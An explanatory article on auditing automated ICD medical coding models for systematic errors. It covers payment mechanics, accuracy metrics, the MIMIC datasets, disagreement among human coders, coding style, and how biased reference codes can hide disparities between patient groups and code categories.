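# Bias assessment of automated medical coders: testing a trained classifier for harmful systematic errors across patient groups and code categories

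## What automated medical coders do and what bias means in them

Medical coding means translating clinical notes into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. Most health systems use codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The United States has its own version for diagnoses, ICD-10-CM, with more than 70,000 codes. Trained people do this work by hand or with the help of software. An automated medical coder is a trained model that takes a note and assigns the ICD codes itself. Such models make at least one mistake on almost every hospital stay. A bias audit tests whether the mistakes fall more heavily on some patients or some kinds of code, and whether they do harm.

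### From a hospital stay to a payment

In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old woman with heart failure and diabetes enters a US hospital with pneumonia. During her stay, staff add test results and notes to her electronic record. When she leaves, her doctor writes a summary of her diagnoses and treatment, called a discharge summary. A clinical coder then reviews the record and assigns ICD codes. *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025) describes a US workflow in which those codes place the stay in a diagnosis-related group (DRG), a class of cases that need similar resources. Each group has its own payment rate.

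Manual coding is slow and involves more than matching words. An inpatient case takes about 30 minutes on average, according to *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025). Coders look up a clinical term in an alphabetical index, find the most specific code that applies in the ICD hierarchy, and check it against 115 pages of official guidelines. "Sepsis", for example, occurs 39 times across several chapters of the classification. The index lists A22.7 for sepsis caused by anthrax and T81.44 for sepsis following a procedure.

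How the codes turn into money is easiest to see in Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024), a guide from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, lists the inputs: one principal diagnosis, up to 24 secondary diagnoses, up to 25 procedures, and a few patient characteristics such as age and sex. Most groups come in two or three severity levels, and a secondary diagnosis that counts as a complication or comorbidity can lift a stay from one level to the next. There are now 768 groups, by the count in HFMA's *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates*, a spreadsheet from the Healthcare Financial Management Association. Every group has a weight that reflects how costly its patients usually are. CMS's *Acute Inpatient PPS*, the Medicare agency's own description of the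 system, gives the core of the calculation:

payment = base rate × DRG weight

HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) lists national rates for the year that began in October 2026 of $4,520.83 for labour, $2,328.65 for other operating costs and $540.03 for capital. These add up to $7,389.51 before adjustments for local wages and the type of hospital. Suppose the woman's stay has a weight of 1.0 without her heart failure code and 1.5 with it (both weights are invented). The hospital then receives about $7,390 without the code and about $11,084 with it, a difference of roughly $3,695. If another code on her list had already raised the stay to the higher weight, leaving out the heart failure code would not have changed the payment.

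Payment is only one use of the codes. Researchers count them to estimate how common a disease is. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists epidemiology and clinical decision support alongside billing. The codes also stay in the patient's record. If the coder omits the woman's diabetes, her payment group may not change, but any study that identifies diabetics by their codes will miss her, and a clinician who later relies on the coded list will not see the condition. Motzfeldt and colleagues warn that coding errors can lead to mistreatment of patients as well as lost revenue.

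### Coding as multi-label classification

A stay usually needs many codes, so researchers treat the task as multi-label classification. Let C = {c₁, …, c_L} be the set of available codes and x the note. The reference codes, which count as correct in scoring, form a subset Y of C. From x, the model predicts a set Ŷ that should be as close to Y as possible.

A classifier does this by giving every code c_j a score p_j between 0 and 1 and then keeping the codes whose score reaches a decision threshold t:

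Ŷ = { c_j : p_j ≥ t }

If the invented patient's scores are 0.92 for pneumonia, 0.61 for heart failure and 0.41 for diabetes, the model omits diabetes at a threshold of 0.45 and includes it at 0.40. A lower threshold recovers more true codes but also adds more false ones. Gan and colleagues criticise the many studies that fix the threshold at 0.5 without giving a reason. Tuning the threshold on held-out notes is better, but this practice still sets one value for all codes, although codes differ in how common they are and how serious a mistake is. Some of the unevenness in a model's errors may therefore come from the threshold rather than the scores.

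### The kinds of system in use

Trained classifiers are the oldest of the current designs. The usual benchmark is PLM-ICD, which Huang, Tsai and Chen (2022), in *PLM-ICD*, built on a language model with biomedical pretraining. Models of that type accept about 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), while notes in a common research dataset average about 2,000, so PLM-ICD splits the note into segments, encodes each one and joins the results. It then applies per-code attention. For each code j the model computes a weight a_ji for every token i, with the weights adding up to one, and uses them to average the token representations h_i into a summary of the note for that code alone:

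d_j = Σ_i a_ji h_i, and p_j = sigmoid(ℓ_j · d_j)

Here ℓ_j is a vector that the model learns for code j, and the sigmoid function maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model can thus give most weight to the chest X-ray when scoring the pneumonia code and to the insulin when scoring the diabetes code. Training pushes each score towards 1 where the human coder assigned the code and towards 0 where the coder did not. The target is the coder's decision, so whether the patient had the disease affects the target only through that decision.

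Generative language models write the codes as text, and a small program turns the text into a set of codes. These models produce no list of scores and use no threshold, so a code is missing from the output because the model didn't write it.

Agents assign codes by looking them up. *Code Like Humans* follows four fixed steps modelled on how human coders work: extract the passages that might justify a code, find candidate codes in the alphabetical index, check them against the hierarchy and the guidelines, and reconcile the final list. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead let a language model choose when to use each of nine search and reference tools. Their software rejects any code that an earlier search did not return, so the agent cannot submit an invented one.

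### The MIMIC datasets

Most published results on these systems come from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, whose records make up the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care (MIMIC) databases. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016), the older version still in wide use, covers more than 40,000 critical-care patients between 2001 and 2012. The current version, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 546,028 hospitalisations of 223,452 people from 2008 to 2022. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) added 331,794 discharge summaries. Researchers keep returning to MIMIC because the alternatives are much smaller. Gan and colleagues mention two other public datasets, with 978 and 1,000 admissions.

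The reference codes in MIMIC are billing codes, which trained professionals assigned after reviewing signed notes (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). Those professionals could consult the whole record, but most experiments give the model only the discharge summary, so some reference codes have no support in the text the model receives. The database records sex, age and type of insurance, which makes it possible to compare patient groups. To protect privacy, its makers replaced names and places in the notes with underscores, so a model trained on these notes cannot learn from patients' names. According to *A Unified Review of Deep Learning for Automated Medical Coding* (2022), the MIMIC-III notes are all in English and reflect US coding practice no later than 2012. A disparity found in MIMIC may therefore not hold for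 automated coders outside the one Boston hospital that supplied the data.

### Measures of accuracy

Every standard measure starts from three counts. A true positive (TP) is a reference code that the model assigned, a false positive (FP) is a code that the model assigned and the reference lacks, and a false negative (FN) is a reference code that the model missed. Then:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of assigned codes that are correct
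- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of reference codes that the model found
- false negative rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. With thousands of codes and thousands of notes, someone has to decide how to combine the counts, and there are several ways to do it. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions before computing anything. Macro-F1 computes a separate F1 for each code and averages over the L codes. Sample-averaged F1 computes one for each note and averages over the N notes:

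- micro-F1 = 2ΣTP_j / (2ΣTP_j + ΣFP_j + ΣFN_j), summing over codes j
- macro-F1 = (1/L) Σ F1_j
- sample-averaged F1 = (1/N) Σ 2|Ŷ_i ∩ Y_i| / (|Ŷ_i| + |Y_i|), summing over notes i

Micro and macro recall can differ widely. Suppose a model has only two codes to assign. The common one belongs on 100 notes, and the model finds it on 90. The rare one belongs on 10 notes, and the model finds it on 1. Micro recall, which pools the two codes, is 91/110, or 83%. Macro recall, which averages the recall for each code, is the average of 90% and 10%, or 50%. Because micro recall measures the share of all reference codes the model finds, a model can score well on it while missing the rare code for nine of the ten patients with that condition.

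Averaging F1 over notes counts each note equally, so patients with short code lists get more weight than they do in micro-F1. If a model finds 18 of the 20 codes on one note and 1 of the 2 codes on another, and adds no false ones, its micro-F1 is 93% but its sample-averaged F1 is 81%.

The gap between micro and macro scores is just as plain in real systems. Wang and colleagues compared PLM-ICD with Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on the full set of MIMIC-IV codes that remained after they removed the very rarest:

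| System | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 59.6% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, best result from prompting alone | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B after training on notes with their codes | 52.0% | 20.0% |
| The same model after further training that rewards the F1 of each note | 58.6% | 20.6% |

Training on coded notes turned generative coders from useless to competitive, so the better ones now learn from the same human decisions as the classifiers. The agents of Yock and colleagues were not trained on MIMIC codes. On common codes, the classifier PLM-ICD still led with a micro-F1 of 0.66, against 0.61 for the fixed workflow and 0.58 for the free agent, both running on the language model Claude Opus 4.6. The ranking changed on rare codes, where classifiers are weak, and newer language models may change it again.

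None of these scores is close to perfect. Gan and colleagues report that none of six classifiers, including PLM-ICD, reproduced the complete set of reference codes on more than 1.1% of stays. It is therefore more useful to ask which patient groups and code categories an automated coder's errors affect than whether it makes errors.

### Systematic error and three senses of bias

A systematic error is one that recurs predictably for a kind of patient, note or code. The model in the two-code example misses 17% of reference codes. If those misses were spread uniformly at random, every patient and every code would face the same risk, and past errors would not help predict the next ones. If the model keeps missing the rare code in nine out of ten cases on new notes, the error is systematic, whatever the average error rate.

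People call such errors "bias" in at least three senses, and an audit that runs them together will misread its own results.

One kind of bias is uneven accuracy, meaning that the model's error rate, measured against the reference codes, differs between subgroups of patients or between categories of code. If the false negative rate is 20% for women and 15% for men, the disparity is 5 percentage points. The disparity alone is not enough to identify the cause, because women and men in the dataset may have different conditions and different numbers of codes per note. A model that ignored sex could still produce the same disparity.

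Bias can also mean that a model's codes depend on the patient's identity. To test for this, an assessor changes "a 70-year-old woman" to "a 70-year-old man" in a note, leaves every clinical fact alone, and checks whether the codes change. If the heart failure score falls from 0.61 to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.45, the model no longer assigns that code. This test needs no reference codes, and it can expose a problem that overall error rates hide. For example, a model might miss extra heart failure codes in women and extra depression codes in men but have the same overall error rate for both. Some dependence is legitimate, because a pregnancy code should respond to the patient's sex.

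The remaining sense is the faithful copying of biased human coding, which is the hardest to detect because the model looks accurate. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, estimated that human coders had under-coded the most frequent codes in MIMIC-III by up to 35%. That figure does not show whether the omissions affect some patients more than others. Suppose they did, and coders recorded a documented condition for 90 of the 100 patients who had it in one group, but for only 65 of 100 in another. Measured against their codes, a model that copied the coders perfectly would have 100% recall in both groups and no disparity, even though it missed 10 patients in one group and 35 in the other. Training it on more data with the same omissions would make it reproduce them more reliably.

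A model can be biased in any one of these senses without the others, so no single test covers them all. An audit has to work through a series of questions, and the order matters, because a gap in error rates means little until the auditor has settled what an error is:

1. What counts as an error, given that human coders disagree with one another?
2. On which kinds of code does the model fail most often?
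3. Do error rates differ between groups of patients?
4. Is a difference between groups larger than chance would produce, and what causes it?
5. Does the model's output change when only the patient's stated identity changes?
6. Are there groups with high error rates that nobody thought to name in advance?
7. Which of the mistakes do harm, and to whom?
8. Do the answers still hold once the system is in daily use?

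## What counts as an error when human coders disagree

An audit's error rate measures how often the model disagrees with the reference codes. If the model assigns a code for heart failure and the human coder did not, the scorer records a false positive, even when the patient had heart failure and the coder overlooked it. Auditors therefore need to check first how accurate the human codes are and, more importantly for a bias audit, whether they are equally accurate for every patient group.

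### How accurate human coders are

Published estimates of human accuracy run from 50% to 98%, partly because researchers measure different things. Gan and colleagues collected figures for two measures. The exact match rate is the share of stays on which the coder's whole list is right. It was 54% in a UK study of 50 episodes of care, and it averaged 67.5% over four months at one UK hospital. Code accuracy gives credit for partly correct lists. Gan and colleagues define it as the Jaccard score, which divides the number of codes that two lists share by the number that appear on either:

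J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

They cite a UK median code accuracy of 83.2% across 32 studies, with a range of 50% to 98%.

However, those 32 studies defined errors differently. Most checked a code's first four characters, but some checked only three. Suppose a coder and a reviewer each list five codes for a stay and differ only on the patient's constipation, which the coder records as K59.00 (unspecified) and the reviewer as K59.09 (other). The exact match rate for this stay is 0%. The Jaccard score is 4/6, or 67%, and the share of the coder's codes that the reviewer confirms is 4/5, or 80%. If only the first three or four characters count, the lists are identical and the coder scores 100% on all three measures.

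Who does the checking also matters. Searle and colleagues point out that some of the UK studies used lay people instead of qualified coders, and they suspect that true accuracy is lower than the published figures. In another common design, reviewers check only the codes already on the list, so a coder who left out half of a patient's conditions could still score 100%. For example, *Vascular disease in women*, a comparison of hospital and general practice records in England, cites a review of 25 UK studies in which reviewers confirmed 80% of coded diagnoses overall, with individual studies ranging from 51% to 96%.

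Automated coders do worse than human coders. Gan and colleagues report that the classifier PLM-ICD had a Jaccard score of 42% to 47% on full codes and 51% to 55% on the first three characters, depending on the version of MIMIC. These scores are only loosely comparable with the human coders' 83.2%, because UK reviewers checked the human coders' work, while the model had to match the codes that one Boston hospital had assigned.

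### Faults in the MIMIC codes

Some of the Boston codes have no support in the text that the model reads, and other codes that the text does support are missing.

*From Documents to Spans* (2026) explains that the public release of MIMIC-IV leaves out some of the documents that the hospital's coders used. Yock and colleagues cite coded conditions that are absent from the note as a reason to treat absolute F1 values as uncertain. Estimates of how many such codes there are vary widely. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) had medical professionals search 150 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries for text that supported the assigned codes. The professionals found supporting text for 2,223 of 2,422 codes, which leaves 8% without any. In *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) had professional coders code 302 inpatient charts from MIMIC-III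 from scratch, then look again for any hospital code they had not assigned themselves. The coders agreed with 2,370 of the hospital's 5,250 codes, or 45%.

Missing documents explain part of that low figure. More than 37% of the charts had no operative notes, so the coders could not assign procedure codes, which made up a third of the codes they failed to confirm. Excluding those procedure codes, roughly 1,930 codes, or 37% of the hospital's list, still lack confirmation. Cheng and colleagues think coding guidelines had changed since the hospital did its work, but they could not check. The two tasks also differed. Someone looking for evidence of a particular code may find it more easily than a coder who is building a list, and a medical professional may accept evidence that a coder would not.

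A model's score depends on the reference codes used to judge it. Li and colleagues report that, of the eight codes PLM-ICD ranked highest on each note, 78% matched the original MIMIC-III codes, but only 55% matched the codes from *MDACE*.

The main evidence on omitted codes is older. When Searle and colleagues examined MIMIC-III in 2020, its codes had never had a second check. They used a tool that recognises medical terms to search for the 400 most common codes in the list of discharge diagnoses, which 92% of the summaries contain. A qualified coder and a doctoral student then examined a sample of the suggested codes that the hospital had not assigned, and judged 88% of them correct. For hypertension, the most common code, the tool found 3,312 potentially missing cases, or 16%. The *MDACE* coders, who worked by hand, added about 3.5 codes per chart that the hospital's list lacked. The newer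 check on MIMIC-IV cannot show whether omissions persist there, because its annotators started from the codes the hospital had assigned.

In the 2020 results, the number of potentially missed codes rose with the length of the diagnosis list (a correlation of 0.50), while the number of assigned codes hardly did (0.17). Some of that rise is expected because a longer list has more codes to miss. But if coders under time pressure also miss a larger share of the codes on a long list, groups with many conditions per stay, such as older people, will have less complete reference codes.

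A model can learn one hospital's coding habits, including its faults. In *Read, Attend, and Code*, Kim and Ganapathi (2021) hired two certified coders to code 508 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and compared their codes with the hospital's. A model trained on the hospital's codes reached a pooled Jaccard score of 42%, 3.9 times the hired coders' score. The comparison favors the model because the coders saw only the summary and had to pick from a list of 4,075 codes on an unfamiliar website. Kim and Ganapathi do not claim superhuman accuracy and regard neither set of human codes as the absolute truth. Still, a gap this large suggests the model had learned local conventions that two experienced outsiders could not have known.

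### Coding style

Coders can disagree without either making a mistake. In *Exploring the Consistency, Quality and Challenges in Manual and Automated Coding* (2023), two people independently coded diagnoses from hospital outpatient letters, using the clinical terminology SNOMED CT instead of ICD. They chose exactly the same code in 73% of cases, yet 98% of the human codes were rated good or acceptable.

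Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, tried to separate disagreements caused by error from those caused by style in ICD coding. They used notes from 110 visits in ACI-Bench, a public set of outpatient notes, that two teams had already coded separately. One team used two coders per note and settled their differences, and the other used a single coder. The average Jaccard score between the teams was 73%. Two clinical coders then judged whether each code was defensible and gave a written reason for each rejection. They accepted 202 of the 225 codes from the double-coding team and 197 of the 228 from the single-coder team. Removing the rejected codes raised agreement only to 77%.

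For one note, the two teams' lists had no code in common. Both teams coded the patient's constipation, but one chose K59.09 and the other K59.00. One team also recorded an administrative code, Z28.310 (not vaccinated against COVID-19), while the other recorded the patient's quadriplegia. A professional auditor judged all four codes defensible.

Shing and colleagues call the systematic part of coder disagreement coding style, meaning a coder's or site's consistent policy on what to code and how much documentation to require. They write the task as p(code | note, ψ), where ψ is the style. Style determines which codes a coder picks from those the guidelines allow for a note.

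Their audit can miss under-coding because the reviewers judged only the codes that each team had assigned, not the ones it had left out. If one team omits a code that the guidelines require, the other team's code passes as defensible and the disagreement counts as a difference in style. Some of the remaining 23% may therefore be errors.

Shing and colleagues wrote a rubric to measure style, with ten dimensions each scored from 1 to 5. The last four concern CPT (Current Procedural Terminology) codes, which US providers use to bill for procedures and visits.

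| Dimension | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem scope | Chief complaint only | Every documented problem |
| Inferential aggressiveness | Only conditions that the note names | Conditions inferred from tests, drugs or context |
| Administrative completeness | No Z codes (circumstances that affect care) | All applicable Z codes |
| Specificity preference | Always the unspecified code | The most specific code that the coder can infer |
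| Active management threshold | Only conditions whose treatment changed | Any documented condition |
| Comorbidity inclusion | Only the focal condition | All comorbidities mentioned |
| Procedural evidence threshold | Full administrative details required | Procedure inferred from context |
| Visit level philosophy | Lowest defensible level | Highest supportable level |
| Modifier application | Only when required | Liberal use |
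| Diagnosis–procedure linkage | Single most relevant diagnosis | All remotely related diagnoses |

A language model scored 150 coded encounters from each of five datasets, and the averages became that dataset's style profile. The researchers turned each score into a written instruction and placed the instructions ahead of new notes for the coding model, Claude Opus 4.8, to follow. They did no retraining. As controls, they also tried profiles in which every score was 1 or every score was 5. The sample-averaged F1 scores for ICD codes were:

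| Dataset | No style given | Matching style | All scores 1 | All scores 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarised outpatient conversations | 44.5 | 59.1 | 35.2 | 31.0 |
| Outpatient notes from several hospitals | 28.8 | 55.2 | 51.1 | 14.4 |
| ACI-Bench, double-coding team | 47.7 | 69.6 | 50.7 | 27.5 |
| ACI-Bench, single-coder team | 45.8 | 65.9 | 54.4 | 25.3 |
| MIMIC-IV inpatient summaries | 48.8 | 46.1 | 10.7 | 38.4 |

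Prompting with a matching style profile raised F1 on every outpatient dataset, by as much as 26 points. It also narrowed the gap between four prompting methods, whose average scores ranged from 39 to 49 without a profile and from 52 to 56 with one. A good part of the apparent model error was therefore a mismatch of coding conventions. These conventions may be simple, though. On the outpatient notes from several hospitals, the all-1 profile, an instruction to code as little as possible, accounted for 22 of the 26 points. For procedure codes, F1 rose by only 5.4 points on one dataset and fell by 1.6 on the other.

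The rubric also does not explain the disagreement that the study began with. The two ACI-Bench teams disagree on about a quarter of their codes, but their average profiles are nearly identical. Shing and colleagues conclude that style has dimensions that the rubric does not capture, and they treat their gains as a lower bound.

On MIMIC-IV, the matching style lowered F1 by 2.7 points. Shing and colleagues suspect that the rubric's range is too narrow. They designed it on outpatient notes, which averaged 2.3 codes each, while MIMIC-IV stays average 14.5. The hospital already scores 4.5 out of 5 for problem scope and 4.0 for comorbidities, so the instructions can barely distinguish its style from coding everything. The extreme profiles still changed the results sharply, which shows that the model was following instructions. The unreleased documents may also have contributed to the drop, because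 a style instruction cannot help a model find a condition that the summary does not mention.

Patients are not spread evenly across sites, which complicates a bias audit. If most patients in one group attend a clinic that codes only the chief complaint, their reference codes will omit conditions that another clinic would record. The difference in coding style, whether it comes from payment rules or something else, then looks like a difference between patients. Some coding styles are also harmful or break the rules. For example, some coders record diagnoses that the doctor described only as probable, although in outpatient care they should code only confirmed ones, as *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025) points out.

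### Whether coders treat patients differently

Reference codes could also differ between groups because coders respond to who the patient is. Torres, Hessler-Jones and colleagues (2019), in *An online experiment to assess bias in professional medical coding*, tested this with 586 professional coders in the United States. Each coder read up to six short descriptions of medical visits: new diabetes, a sore throat, rheumatoid arthritis, hypertension, an asthma attack and chest pain. For each visit, they chose a level-of-service code, a CPT code that reflects how much work the visit involved, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers adapted the descriptions from certification exam questions and picked ones without a clear right answer, since bias is unlikely to change a coder's choice when the answer is obvious.

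The researchers randomly assigned each coder to a comparison of race, age, disability, gender or social need (insecure housing or food). Within each comparison, coders read the same visits in the same order, but a second random assignment determined which version of the patient they saw. Differences in the average level could therefore come only from the patient's description or from chance.

Four of the 30 tests showed a difference. Coders gave older adults a higher level than middle-aged patients for rheumatoid arthritis (by 0.30 of a level) and diabetes (0.28). They gave women a lower level than men for asthma (0.25) and rheumatoid arthritis (0.20). None of the six visits showed a significant difference by race or social need. When the researchers pooled coders who had read identical descriptions in different comparisons, the coders had given women with a sore throat a higher level than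 men, so the direction of the gender effect was inconsistent.

Torres and colleagues warn that chance alone could produce up to two positive results in 30 tests. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because three of the four results met only a 10% significance threshold, at which chance would produce about three. The experiment found no racial differences, but the standard errors for race were about 0.14 of a level, so it could not rule out a difference of about a quarter of a level on any one visit.

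Fewer than 1% of the people invited took part, and they worked without the time pressure of a real coding job. Every coder received equally complete documentation and assigned a visit level rather than a list of diagnoses. The experiment is mildly reassuring about prejudice among coders, but it does not show whether doctors write less about some patients, whether sites differ in style, or whether coders miss more in long and complicated records.

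### How biased codes hide bias

When models are judged against coders' decisions, a model that copies uneven coding shows no disparity, and a fairer model can look worse. Suppose that 100 patients in group A and 100 in group B have a condition, and that coders record it for 90 in group A and 60 in group B. The copying model reproduces the coders' decisions exactly. The fairer model assigns the code to 90 patients in each group, including everyone the coders recorded. Neither model assigns the code to anyone without the condition.

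| Model and group | True positives, by the coders' codes | False positives | False negatives | F1 | Patients really missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model, group A | 90 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10 |
| Copying model, group B | 60 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 40 |
| Even-handed model, group A | 90 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10 |
| Even-handed model, group B | 60 | 30 | 0 | 80% | 10 |

The even-handed model misses equally few patients in each group, but the scorer counts 30 of its correct codes in group B as false positives. An auditor who compares false negative rates will find no disparity in either model, because the rate is zero for both models in both groups. An auditor who compares precision will find a disparity of 33 percentage points, but in the even-handed model instead of the copying one. A developer who picks the model with the higher F1 will choose the copying model.

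The table assumes that the even-handed model finds all 60 patients that coders recorded in group B, which favors the model. If the 10 patients it misses are all among those 60, the model has 40 false positives and 10 false negatives in that group.

Errors in the reference codes do not always distort a comparison. Suppose the coders miss the condition at random in 25 patients of each group, and a third model finds 90% of the patients who have the condition in group A and 60% in group B. Among the 75 recorded patients in each group, the model will still find about 90% and 60%, so the measured disparity in false negative rates will be about the same. Omissions can distort the comparison when the coders make them more often in one group, or when the model has learned to omit the same patients as the coders.

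The argument assumes we know how many patients have the condition, but in practice an auditor usually has only the coders' counts of 90 and 60. If only 60 patients in group B have the condition, a model with the same scores is over-coding 30 people. The auditor cannot tell from the reference codes whether a model is over-coding or being unfairly penalised, and so needs other evidence.

### Better reference codes and what they still miss

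The most direct check is independent double coding, in which two coders code the same note separately. It shows how much of a model's apparent error lies within the range of human disagreement. The main obstacle is cost. Searle and colleagues estimated that two coders would need about 115 weeks and $316,000 to re-code all 52,726 MIMIC-III admissions, at five minutes per summary. At the 2.5 inpatient charts per hour that Kim and Ganapathi describe as typical, the same job would take more than ten years. An auditor can re-code a sample instead, but agreement does not prove that the codes are right, because two coders who learned the same conventions will miss the same 40 patients in group B and agree perfectly.

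Expert adjudication goes a step further and settles each disagreement. In *MDACE*, two inpatient coders worked separately on three charts, then reviewed their differences, and a supervisor decided whatever they could not resolve. Cheng and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, so an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha rose from 0.53 to 0.97 after the review. Some of the early disagreement was over codes for symptoms and external causes, which billing does not require and only some coders recorded. The review set a common policy on these codes, though another supervisor might have chosen a different policy.

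The ACI-Bench audit allows a rough estimate of how much adjudication improves codes. The double-coded set came from Yuan and colleagues, who had an arbiter resolve every disagreement. Auditors found 89.8% of its codes defensible, against 86.4% in the single-coder set, so about a tenth of the adjudicated codes still failed.

For evidence-linked labels, the coder marks the words in the record that justify each code. The *MDACE* inpatient charts contain 3,934 such passages, 87% of them in discharge summaries. These links let an auditor set aside codes the model had no chance of finding and check a disputed code in seconds. The method exposes over-coding well but omissions poorly, because a code that nobody assigned has no passage attached. It also cannot reveal a condition the doctor never wrote down.

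For that, the auditor needs evidence from outside the note, such as laboratory results, prescriptions, disease registers or general practice records. *Sensitivity of Administrative Coding in Identifying Inpatient Acute Strokes Complicating Procedures*, a study in Oxfordshire, examined how well hospital codes captured strokes in patients who were already in hospital for another reason. It suggests that ward teams' uncertainty about the diagnosis could explain why some strokes were missing from the codes. In such cases the omission starts with the clinicians, so re-coding the notes would not recover the missing strokes.

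Outside evidence also changes what counts as an error. Searle and colleagues point out that coders are not allowed to infer a diagnosis from a test result if the doctor has not stated it. If a blood test indicates diabetes but the doctor never recorded it, the patient can be missing from the diabetes statistics even though the coder, or a model that follows the coding rules, did nothing wrong. An auditor has to decide in advance whether to judge codes against what the patient had or what the note documents, and use the same standard for every group.

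Test results can also be biased. Suppose doctors order the blood test for 90 of the 100 diabetics in group A but only 60 of the 100 in group B. A reference standard built on those results would contain 90 cases from group A and 60 from group B, the same counts as the biased codes it was meant to correct. Many conditions, including most psychiatric ones, have no laboratory test.

An auditor with a limited budget might have experts review only the codes on which the model and the original coder disagree. In the worked example, experts with enough evidence would find that the patients with the 30 disputed codes in group B do have the condition, and would clear the even-handed model. They would not find the 10 patients in each group whom both the coders and the model had missed. To find those patients, the auditor has to draw a random sample from each group and have reviewers code the records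 without seeing the original coder's or the model's codes.

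## Errors by type of code

A model can have a good overall score even if it finds nearly all the heart disease codes and none of the codes for falls, so an auditor has to sort the codes into categories and score each category separately. The choice of categories matters because a failure that is obvious in one grouping can be missed in another.

### Four ways to group codes

Studies most often group codes by how frequently they appear in the training data. Yock and colleagues call a code rare if it appears up to 100 times, uncommon from 101 to 1,000, and common above that. Such labels mean little without the numbers, because papers define them differently. Sved and Lu (2026), in *ShifaMind*, split their codes into "head", "mid" and "tail" groups, but they studied only 50 codes, and even the least frequent appeared in 9,435 admissions, so every code in their tail would count as common under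 Yock and colleagues' definition.

A second option is to group codes by ICD chapter. A code's first letter usually identifies its chapter: J for respiratory disease, S and T for injuries and poisoning, V to Y for the external causes of injuries, and Z for circumstances that affect care, such as a history of smoking.

To group errors by specificity, the auditor scores the full codes, then scores only their first three characters, so that the constipation codes K59.00 and K59.09 count as a match. If the second score is much higher, the model is identifying the right conditions but assigning the wrong variants.

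Codes also differ in the guidelines that govern them. A coder can assign the code for hypertension from a single phrase, but the record of a woman who broke her hip falling on the stairs at home needs codes for the injury, the fall and where it happened. The final characters of the injury and fall codes also have to agree.

Every grouping of codes needs a rule for false positives, because they have no reference code. Yock and colleagues count each false positive under the code that the model wrongly assigned, while a missed code counts under its reference code. Suppose ten notes need a rare code, and the model assigns a related common code to six of them instead. The rare band then has four true positives, six false negatives and no false positives, which gives 100% precision and 40% recall. The six false positives go to the common band, where they barely lower precision because there are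 thousands of correct codes. An auditor who looked only at precision would wrongly conclude that the model made no errors on rare codes.

### What the 50-code test leaves out

Many researchers test their models on the 50 most frequent codes. Eight of the 25 studies that Gan and colleagues list reported results only for these codes. In MIMIC-III, they make up 33.92% of all code occurrences, and no stay has all its codes among them. The 800 most frequent codes include every code assigned to a stay for only 20.48% of stays.

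The test also leaves out some patients, because Wang and colleagues exclude any note that has none of the 50 codes. According to Gan and colleagues, about 6% of MIMIC-III stays have none of these codes.

Researchers sometimes also remove codes that a classifier is known to fail on. Two codes for the place where an injury occurred and one for contact with COVID-19 were frequent enough for Sved and Lu's top 50, but scored near zero in early experiments. Sved and Lu replaced them with codes for abnormal potassium levels and a raised white blood cell count, arguing that discharge notes lack reliable evidence for the original codes. This is reasonable when comparing model designs, but in an audit it would omit failures that should be reported.

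Singh, Torres and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Constrained Policy Learning for Extreme Clinical Code Prediction*, measured how much easier it is to choose from a short list of common codes than from the full set. They trained a small language model to work down the ICD hierarchy from chapters to exact codes, selecting the branches that the note supports at each level. One version chose among the 50 most common codes and another among all 15,761 that occurred in their MIMIC-IV data. They tested each version on 1,000 notes.

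| | 50 codes | 15,761 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Average reference codes per note | 5.3 | 13.2 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.709 | 0.527 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.651 | 0.256 |
| Micro recall on exact codes | 70% | 49% |

Macro-F1 fell much further than micro-F1, so most of the decline is in the less common codes. At chapter level, recall was 80% to 83% with either list, and the gap between the lists widened at each step towards the exact code. Chapter recall is a generous measure because a patient with three heart codes counts as having one circulatory chapter, and the model gets full credit for finding any of the three.

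Part of the drop comes from a shortage of examples. Each version learned from 5,000 of the more than 122,000 available notes, so most rare codes had very few examples. Choosing from a longer list of codes is also harder in itself. Motzfeldt and colleagues could measure this separately because *Code Like Humans* does not learn from coded notes. When they let a mid-sized version choose from about 70,000 codes instead of about 1,000, micro-F1 fell from 0.38 to 0.32 and macro-F1 from 0.24 to 0.14.

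Testing on 50 codes can even lead to choosing the wrong model. Gan and colleagues cite CAML, an early classifier with per-code attention, which scored lower than a simpler network on 50 codes but higher on the full set.

Even a "full" test leaves out many codes. Wang and colleagues' full set omits codes that appear fewer than ten times in the training data, and MIMIC-IV contains only 18.78% of the roughly 139,000 ICD-10 diagnosis and procedure codes. A hospital with different patients will need codes on which nobody has tested the model.

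### Rare codes

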